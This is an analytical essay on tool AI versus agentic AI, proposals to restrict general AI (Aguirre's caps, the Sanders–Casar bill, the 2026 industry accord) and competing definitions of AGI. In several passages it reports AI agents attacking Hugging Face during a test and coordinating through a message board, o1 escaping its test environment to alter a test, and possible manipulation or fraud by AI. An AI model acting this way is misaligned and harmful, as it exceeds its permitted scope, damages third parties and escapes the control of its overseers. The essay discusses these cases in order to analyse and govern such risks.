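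Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since their thesis didn't depend on one product. By the same reasoning, one impressive model wouldn't refute it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more serious challenge. The expectation that unreliable systems will fail in minor jobs is reassuring only if those failures do little harm, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important job. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had left off its usual safeguards, which is the kind of institutional failure they worry about. But the agents also escaped through previously unknown security flaws, which are harder to prepare for than a market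 crash. An exchange knows what a crash looks like, so it can write a rule for falling prices in advance.

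## Could narrow tools deliver the benefits without AGI?

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to cope with AI's failures. Other writers want people to build AI only as a tool, and not to build autonomous general systems. Much of what people want from AI, including new medicines, seems possible with tools alone, though it would probably come later. The harder problems are defining what counts as a tool and stopping companies from turning one into an agent.

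### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for "tool AI" in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about superintelligent agents, for neglecting tool AI as an alternative. His example, as reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

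*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions, in which both tools and agents first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the best action, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions score well. The post gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but a person reading a tool's list would reject the plan to kill everybody.

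Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by their autonomy rather than their breadth, so a tool in his sense could contain as much knowledge as any AGI. The dirt-collecting office agent would be fairly harmless as a tool, because a manager would read its plan to buy topsoil before anyone carried it out.

Both of these bad plans are easy to recognise, but a plan to build a factory might have thousands of steps, and the person approving it might see only the AI's own summary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, redescribed the tool as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. An oracle of this kind still searches for effective plans, and a person still has to judge them.

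*Tools want to become agents* describes how such a search might favour a plan in which the AI itself acts. A good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, and the AI is one of them. The tool might therefore recommend that its owner let it act, even without any desire for power. The owner could refuse, but would then have to accept a plan that the tool rated lower.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools for two reasons. First, a person who has to approve every recommendation costs money and slows everything down, so a company that removes the person gains an economic advantage. Second, acting helps a system learn. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, whereas an agent can look something up, spend longer on a difficult step or run the experiment it would learn most from. Branwen also warns that a system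 limited to answering questions might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless ones, and that people can misuse even a safe tool.

The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that developers are building agents because their users want them. It adds that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

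The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything, so a passive system can become very capable. But developers then turned such models into agents by adding little more than software tools, as with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded. It seems quite possible to build a general tool, but much harder to prevent it from being turned into an agent.

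### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to get broad abilities without a general agent. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can eventually do what an AGI would do, and it can speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself.

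Drexler's model limits each service to a specific task. It relies mostly on ordinary engineering to enforce those limits. Developers decide what each service receives, what it returns and when it stops, and they also have to control how the services connect. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI gave each agent a separate, bounded task, but many of them ended up working together. Those agents were general models, which are much better at finding ways to do that than a circuit-design tool would be. Even so, a collection of services looks more like an agent as people let software handle more of the connections.

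*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that he assumes, rather than disputes, that concerns about agents are important. The post raises the concern that people could retrain tools, or use the same methods, to make dangerous agents. It concedes that this is hardly an argument against working on tools, since the danger seems to exist everywhere.

### An AI that explains but does not pursue goals

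*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations without trying to achieve anything in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. If a chemist asked whether a compound would damage the liver, the system would give a probability that took several possible explanations into account.

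Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to help human researchers, including AI safety researchers. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that others build anyway. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. This check might have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it regardless.

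A guardrail of this kind would need to understand hacking, persuasion and anything else an agent might try, so the Scientist AI would not be narrow. Its safety depends on having no goals. Even if its designers managed that, somebody could combine it with a short program to make an agent. The program would repeatedly query it for the step most likely to achieve some aim and then carry out that step. The proposal includes no way to force anyone to use the design, and Bengio and his colleagues hope instead to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers.

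### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, pays much more attention to enforcement. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most acute dangers arise when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which Morris and colleagues call performance. His "full" AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a much higher standard than matching ordinary people.

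A system that is strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence is the easiest to manage. Aguirre's examples are an auction-bidding program, which is autonomous, a small language model, which is general, and AlphaGo, which is extremely good at one game. Systems that combine two of these properties are more useful but riskier. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but narrow, while a system that only answers questions can be general and intelligent but passive.

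The law would treat systems with all three properties most severely. Their developers would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. A developer could avoid the stricter rules by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre would count a system as reliably controllable if its developer could quantify the chance of failure and justify the figure, as aircraft makers do. But he thinks an expert virology AI should probably get extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive, which fits the evidence on biological design tools.

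Limits on computing power would back up the law. Aguirre proposes that governments cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which any AI runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. Only a few companies make the necessary chips, and they could design chips that report their location or stop working unless somebody keeps renewing a licence. Phones already have similar security features.

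Computation is an imperfect measure of danger, and Aguirre acknowledges that better methods could make the caps too loose. He cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at recognising images has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, developers would need only a tenth as much after two and a half years. He also notes that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that a very general, capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A product could therefore pass the test when its developer sold it but fail after a customer connected it to other software.

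### Finding a new medicine

AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes are useful in drug discovery, because many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. But a shape doesn't show which protein to target or whether blocking it would help a patient.

People have to choose the target and find a molecule that fits it. Other narrow programs, such as MegaSyn, can suggest candidates, but chemists still have to make them and biologists have to test them in cells and animals. Doctors then try the drug on a few volunteers to check that it is safe, and on larger groups to find out whether it works. Regulators then decide whether the company may sell it. Most candidates fail at one of these stages.

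Aguirre would give biologists and chemists better tools and leave them in charge. But a company might see the work between the tools as obvious to automate, such as reading the latest papers, moving data between programs, ordering laboratory tests and working out why the last batch failed. An agent could do this overnight for fifty candidates at once. As Gwern's argument implies, it could also choose the most informative tests, and a company whose rivals had such an agent would find it hard to do without one.

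Even if an AI agent sped up drug research, trials would still take years, because patients take time to respond to treatment and some side effects appear late. If a drug needs four years of research followed by eight years of trials and approval, an agent that cut the research to one year would reduce the total from twelve years to nine. The agent might save more time by choosing better drug targets, since each failed trial wastes years.

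The four proposals would give the AI different roles in this search.

| Proposal | What the AI could do | What would enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Plan every experiment, while people decide which to run | The company's own restraint |
| Drexler's services | Predict, design and analyse in separate programs with bounded tasks | Developers' controls on each program and its connections |
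| Scientist AI | Compare theories of the disease and estimate a drug's risks | The system's design, if developers choose to adopt it |
| Aguirre's test | Run the search as an agent, if it is narrow, weak or reliably controllable | Courts, regulators and limits on chips |

Aguirre admits that his approach would delay cures and calls this "a real cost". He argues that humanity can build AGI later, once it is safe, and that almost everyone will still benefit. This understates the harm of delay, because people who are dying now can't wait. The delay could still be worth it, depending on how likely a catastrophe is, but experts disagree about that.

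### Attempts to write the line into policy

In October 2025, Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which has no legal force. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The prohibition would not cover narrow tools or an AGI that merely matched people, although such an AGI might help to build the superintelligence that the signatories want to prevent.

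Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to turn a similar idea into law in September 2026. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. That would include AGI, and arguably some existing models. The bill they introduced on 23 September refers to systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also ban any AI that could devise and execute a plan to wipe people out or strip them of control.

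Sanders and Casar would also pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department had staff and rules. Aguirre puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about twice that number, and AlphaFold at one hundred-thousandth as many operations as GPT-4. The pause would therefore not affect AlphaFold, which is below the threshold by a factor of about 50,000. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

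The bill may ban some narrow tools even if they are small. Roll Call reports that it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Officials could interpret this to cover a drug-discovery program like MegaSyn. Such a program is not a precursor to superintelligence in any ordinary sense, though there are good reasons to regulate it.

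*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) says the bill is still in committee and would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

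President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI took a much lighter approach in an accord they signed on 29 September. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

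- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including checks that they don't hack into other systems
- a team to make sure that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

These commitments apply to companies that train and deploy the most advanced ("frontier") models. They wouldn't normally cover a small specialised tool, whether it predicts protein shapes or helps to design viruses. The accord also doesn't limit how general or autonomous a frontier model may become. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Proposals such as Amodei's would at least affect the pace of development.

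### Specialised products built on general models

Separating narrow tools from general AI is difficult because many specialised products now contain a general model. A developer can give a language model instructions and documents about contract law and sell it as a legal assistant. The product has a narrow purpose, but the model inside can still write software or discuss chemistry. If a user gets around the instructions, they can use those abilities.

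A drug-discovery agent would probably be this kind of product. It needs much of a general model's knowledge to read papers, write code and deal with laboratories. Its developer might claim Aguirre's exemption for narrow systems, but a court would have to decide whether to judge the product by its advertised task or by the model's full range of abilities. Judging it by the model's abilities seems safer, because they determine what the agent could do if something went wrong.

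Developers can make a product narrower through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model may lack most of the larger one's abilities, but somebody has to build the larger one first. Aguirre's accounting rules therefore add the compute used to train the larger model to the smaller one's total. This would stop companies from using distillation to get around a cap, but it would also give a modest medical tool at least as high a total as the general model behind it.

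AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows that some valuable tools don't need a general model. Yann LeCun and his colleagues even argue that specialisation is a better aim for AI than generality. But AlphaFold's task is clearly defined and has plenty of data to learn from, unlike choosing a disease target or interpreting a failed experiment.

Aguirre would therefore keep general models, but hold them at roughly human level and train them further for particular jobs. He suggests a developer might use half its permitted computation for general training and half for a narrower range of tasks. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought the models of the time could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody built larger ones. Limiting models in this way would preserve many of the benefits, but companies would still have general models that they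 could turn into agents, so somebody would have to check what the companies connected them to.

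## How is AGI defined and measured?

Any law or contract with special terms for general AI needs a way to tell which systems are general. Researchers and companies have proposed many definitions. Some are based on how many tasks a system does well or how much paid work it could do. Others are based on how quickly it learns, how it would perform in every possible environment, or how its mental abilities compare with a person's.

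Whether existing models count as AGI can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim holds if only task performance counts, but fails under definitions that use psychological tests, learning efficiency or a graded scale of capability. Under an economic definition, it can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers. A single researcher, J. E. Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions and did all the scoring. Someone else might have reached different verdicts, but probably not the same one under every definition.

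### Breadth of performance

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that rates a system by how well it performs on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at only a few doesn't raise its rating. "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert AGI" the 90th and "Exceptional AGI" (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th.

Morris and colleagues compared their levels with nine earlier definitions. They think "Competent AGI" best matches many of these, including Shane Legg's definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closer to "Exceptional AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could attempt a wide range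 of tasks. Morris and colleagues rated those models only "Emerging AGI", because their levels depend on performance as well as breadth. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what the models can do but have different levels in mind.

None of the tasks are physical. This rules out the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Morris and colleagues do require some metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. They also count what a system can do in tests, whether or not anyone has released it, because a company might hold back a capable system for legal or safety reasons.

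Morris and colleagues didn't build the test, and they leave open which tasks it should contain and how many a system must pass. A model that matches the median skilled adult on 85 of 100 tasks would be Competent AGI if the pass mark were 80, but only Emerging AGI if it were 90. They expect the right proportion to be very high but below 100%, since people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent.

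Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that DeepMind's scheme has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. They would use five, according to Lassiter and Bent, based on how many different tasks an agent has mastered. A self-driving car could then be rated more general than a Go program, although both are narrow on DeepMind's scheme.

Morris and colleagues expect many of the concerns about existential risk to emerge at their Exceptional and superhuman levels, when an AI that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them. Below the Expert level, they expect the risks to come mainly from what people do with AI. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the risks don't divide so clearly by level, because an agent that is very good at hacking can cause harm that nobody asked for without matching experts at most other things.

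### Economic output

OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work has the advantage that economists already measure the value of work. But it leaves out abilities that have no clear price. Morris and colleagues also point out that economic figures would not show that a system can do a job if nobody employs it to do that job.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a more specific test: giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. The result would be easy to check, but Morris and colleagues warn that targeting profit alone could make misalignment more likely. The AI might, for example, use fraud to raise its score.

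OpenAI's definition once had legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its main investor. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, so they needed a more exact definition than the charter's.

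OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit. According to documents described by the news site The Information, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test has little to do with generality. A very successful advertising program might pass, while a system that could do any office job might fail if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

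In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison interprets that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. Under the published terms, a declaration of AGI would no longer affect Microsoft's licence or the payments it receives.

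### Efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks. Developers can make a system good at almost any one task by giving it enough examples, so its skill may show only how much they spent on training. In 2019 he proposed measuring "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks instead. This measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. If two people pass the same Finnish exam, one after three months of study and the other after ten years, they score equally on a test of skill, but the faster learner scores higher on Chollet's measure.

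Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put this into practice with unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set. GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on a later version, ARC-AGI-3.

Learning efficiency is important for safety because a system that learns quickly could acquire a dangerous skill after its developers have finished testing it. But it is hard to measure in language models because they are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell whether a model worked out a new puzzle or had already been trained on something similar.

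Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that puzzle tests reveal much about a model's usefulness. They found that on LMArena, a site where users compare models, people did not reliably prefer the answers of models with higher ARC-AGI scores. This is a problem for anyone who uses ARC-AGI to choose an assistant, but less of a problem for Chollet, because learning quickly is different from giving answers people like.

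Dhar and colleagues would drop "intelligence" and measure generality directly, as expected performance over the whole range of tasks a model might face. They also want to know how performance changes with difficulty. Suppose two models each succeed at 80% of tasks, but one fails only at the hardest while the other fails at some trivial ones. Their averages are the same, but the first model's failures are much easier to guard against because a user can predict where they will occur.

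### Performance in every environment

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and summarised them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this summary mathematically.

An environment, in this sense, is anything that gives an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward each time it correctly guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the agent can do no better than always guessing "one", which is right half the time.

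Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- Σ (sigma) means that the terms are added up over E, the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
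- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 to come next. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test.

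A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works.

| Agent | Reward at K = 1 (weight 0.5) | Reward at K = 2 (weight 0.25) | Reward at K = 3 (weight 0.125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in one environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Specialist in two environments | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

How much breadth raises an agent's score depends on the weights given to the environments. The generalist scores higher than the agent that is perfect only in the most heavily weighted environment, but lower than the agent that is perfect in the two simplest environments and useless in the third.

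The weights also depend on which programming language the descriptions use. Legg and Hutter call this language the reference machine. If a different language reversed the order of complexity, the specialist in two environments would score only 0.375, while the generalist would still score 0.61. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for very intelligent agents, but admit they have no elegant way to remove this dependence.

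The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It would be useless if the rules of chess changed, whereas Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn something in many simple environments.

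The same weighting makes the measure a poor guide to danger. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 2^(−1000) to the score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Running a company or persuading a voter must take far more bits to describe than chess, so an agent could become much better at everything people care about while its score hardly changed. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score very highly compared with some learning programs.

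Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops an approximation and describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The original is mainly useful as a theoretical standard.

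### A human cognitive profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the human mind as its standard, which avoids having to account for infinitely many possible environments. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its scoring is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests.

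Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total score, and count 100% as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, writing clearly | 60% | 100% |
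| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing a short list | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a new story or a user's preferences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 40% |
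| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | Reading, comparing and reacting quickly | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets the test's maximum score in mathematics, but it can't store anything new in long-term memory. The ten separate scores are more informative than the total because they show this gap.

The project's website lists scores for only two models, one from 2023 and one from 2025. The 57% score is not an estimate for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model.

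Other researchers could reasonably dispute the equal weights, which count reaction time and similar kinds of speed as much as all of reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out specialised professional knowledge and physical skills, and say that the score doesn't predict how many jobs AI will automate. Nor does the score measure danger. A model could become far better at hacking or virology without gaining a point, because a well-educated adult doesn't normally know much about either.

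### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

When AGI is measured by averaging scores across abilities, excellent mathematics can make up for a lack of memory. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that strengths shouldn't offset such gaps, because mental abilities depend on one another. For example, someone who can't hold a problem in mind will struggle to reason about it, however good their logic is.

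One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a low score in any domain drags down the result. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero on long-term memory storage. If that score rose to 30%, with nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 54%.

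Fourati uses a family of averages controlled by a number *p*. Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average, *p* = 0 gives the geometric mean, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses even more than the geometric mean does. Fourati's coherence score is the average of the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24, more than triple GPT-4's 7, but on this measure it is still much further from AGI than its ordinary average suggests.

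Fourati nevertheless publishes a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, not 0, because Fourati replaces any score of zero with a floor of one millionth to keep the formulas from breaking down. Since the geometric mean multiplies ten scores together, the choice of floor greatly affects the result. If scores run from 0 to 1, a floor of one millionth gives GPT-5 about 15, and Fourati's slightly higher starting average of 58 probably explains the remaining difference. If scores run from 0 to 100, as in Fourati's written formula, the same floor gives about 10. A floor of one percentage point would give 39.

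The score of 16 therefore depends more on the floor than on GPT-5. The coherence score of 24 is more robust, since it would fall by only a point or two without the floor, but it still depends on the range of *p*, which Fourati chose. Fourati notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because two tests can produce similar numbers without measuring the same thing.

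Human cases show why no single way of averaging scores suits every purpose. A person with severe amnesia who can't form new memories would have a geometric mean of zero, as would a blind person who scored zero for visual processing. Few people would conclude that either lacks general intelligence. But an employer hiring someone to manage a two-year project would be right to treat severe amnesia as a serious obstacle, however well the person does at everything else.

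The software around a model can also make up for an ability the model lacks. OpenAI's agents kept their attack on Hugging Face going for days by leaving notes for one another on a message board. A low memory score is therefore limited reassurance if the software can store notes for the model.

### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework continues DeepMind's earlier work on levels of AGI. It lists ten faculties and doesn't combine them into one number. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition draw on several of the others at once.

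Testers would first give an AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

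This makes clear how strong a claim someone is making. A system above the median in all ten faculties does at least as well as half the sample in each, while one at the 99th percentile in all ten does at least as well as almost everyone in the sample in every faculty. A system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work. Burnell and colleagues don't say at what point on this scale a system becomes AGI.

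The framework needs tests that don't exist yet, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary systems and don't profile a real one. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten domains, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and the network.

Their cognitive profile covers only what a system can do, which they distinguish from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the main question was whether the model would go ahead with the attack, since it was already known to be capable of it. Two systems with the same cognitive profile could behave very differently when given the chance to break a rule.

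The three human standards differ more than they seem to. Morris and colleagues compare an AI with people who have the relevant skill, so its Portuguese is judged against that of fluent speakers. Burnell and colleagues compare it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, most of whom speak no Portuguese. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult. The same translation system could therefore be average by the first standard and near the top by the second.

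### Are humans general?

All these human standards assume that people are generally intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) denies this. It argues that evolution shaped people for a limited set of tasks that helped them survive, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are missing. They can't navigate by echo as bats do. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays chess badly compared with an ordinary computer program.

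Goldfeder and colleagues find a fault in each of the main definitions. Those that use people as the standard, including Hendrycks's and Chollet's, are inconsistent, because they treat human intelligence as general when it isn't. Legg and Hutter's is impossible to meet, because no system with limited resources can do well in every computable environment. OpenAI's is too hard to assess, because testers would have to keep adding new kinds of work.

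Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

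They are probably right about that fraction, but this does little to weaken the case for worrying about AGI. Most possible problems interest no one. The fear concerns the relatively few that people solve to earn a living, run governments and defend themselves. A machine that matched people at all of those would be just as powerful if researchers called it specialised.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important they do and also fill gaps in human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This approach has much in common with Chollet's, including the difficulty of deciding which tasks to use. Somebody would also have to decide what is "important". A system that met the definition would be at least as worrying as an AGI.

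Other critics doubt that "general intelligence" refers to anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says there is no such thing, "artificial or natural", and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different abilities can get in each other's way. Young children learn quickly because their minds are flexible, but this flexibility also makes them poor long-term planners. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, adds that tests of general intelligence reflect what a culture values. Many teenagers now pass calculus classes that would have been beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

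These objections count against treating AGI as a single quantity, like temperature, that a good enough instrument could measure. They have less force against a profile of separate abilities, because a profile doesn't assume the abilities have a common cause.

### "Human-level" compared with whom?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" has no fixed reference, because people differ in their education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the results. Majumdar considers a claim of generality undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success and what resources the system may use.

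Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system as an AGI. Suppose the definition requires success on 95% of tasks and a system manages 95.2%. If half a percent of the tasks it can do are replaced by tasks it can't, its rate falls to 94.7% and it no longer qualifies, though the system hasn't changed. Another proof shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI.

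The proofs matter less in practice than they might seem to. Any pass mark creates borderline cases, including the one in a driving test. The same kind of mathematics shows that no program can find every fault in every other program, but engineers still learn a lot from testing aircraft software. The simpler point about specifying the tasks is stronger, because people who say that a model is "at human level" often leave out which humans and which work they mean.

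Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, responds to complaints that AGI is too vague by arguing that people can still approach a vague destination. A driver crossing the American plains towards the Rocky Mountains can tell that the mountains are getting closer without being able to say exactly where they begin. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 support this argument. The ordinary average and Fourati's coherence score give very different estimates of how far GPT-5 was from AGI, but both rose substantially from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

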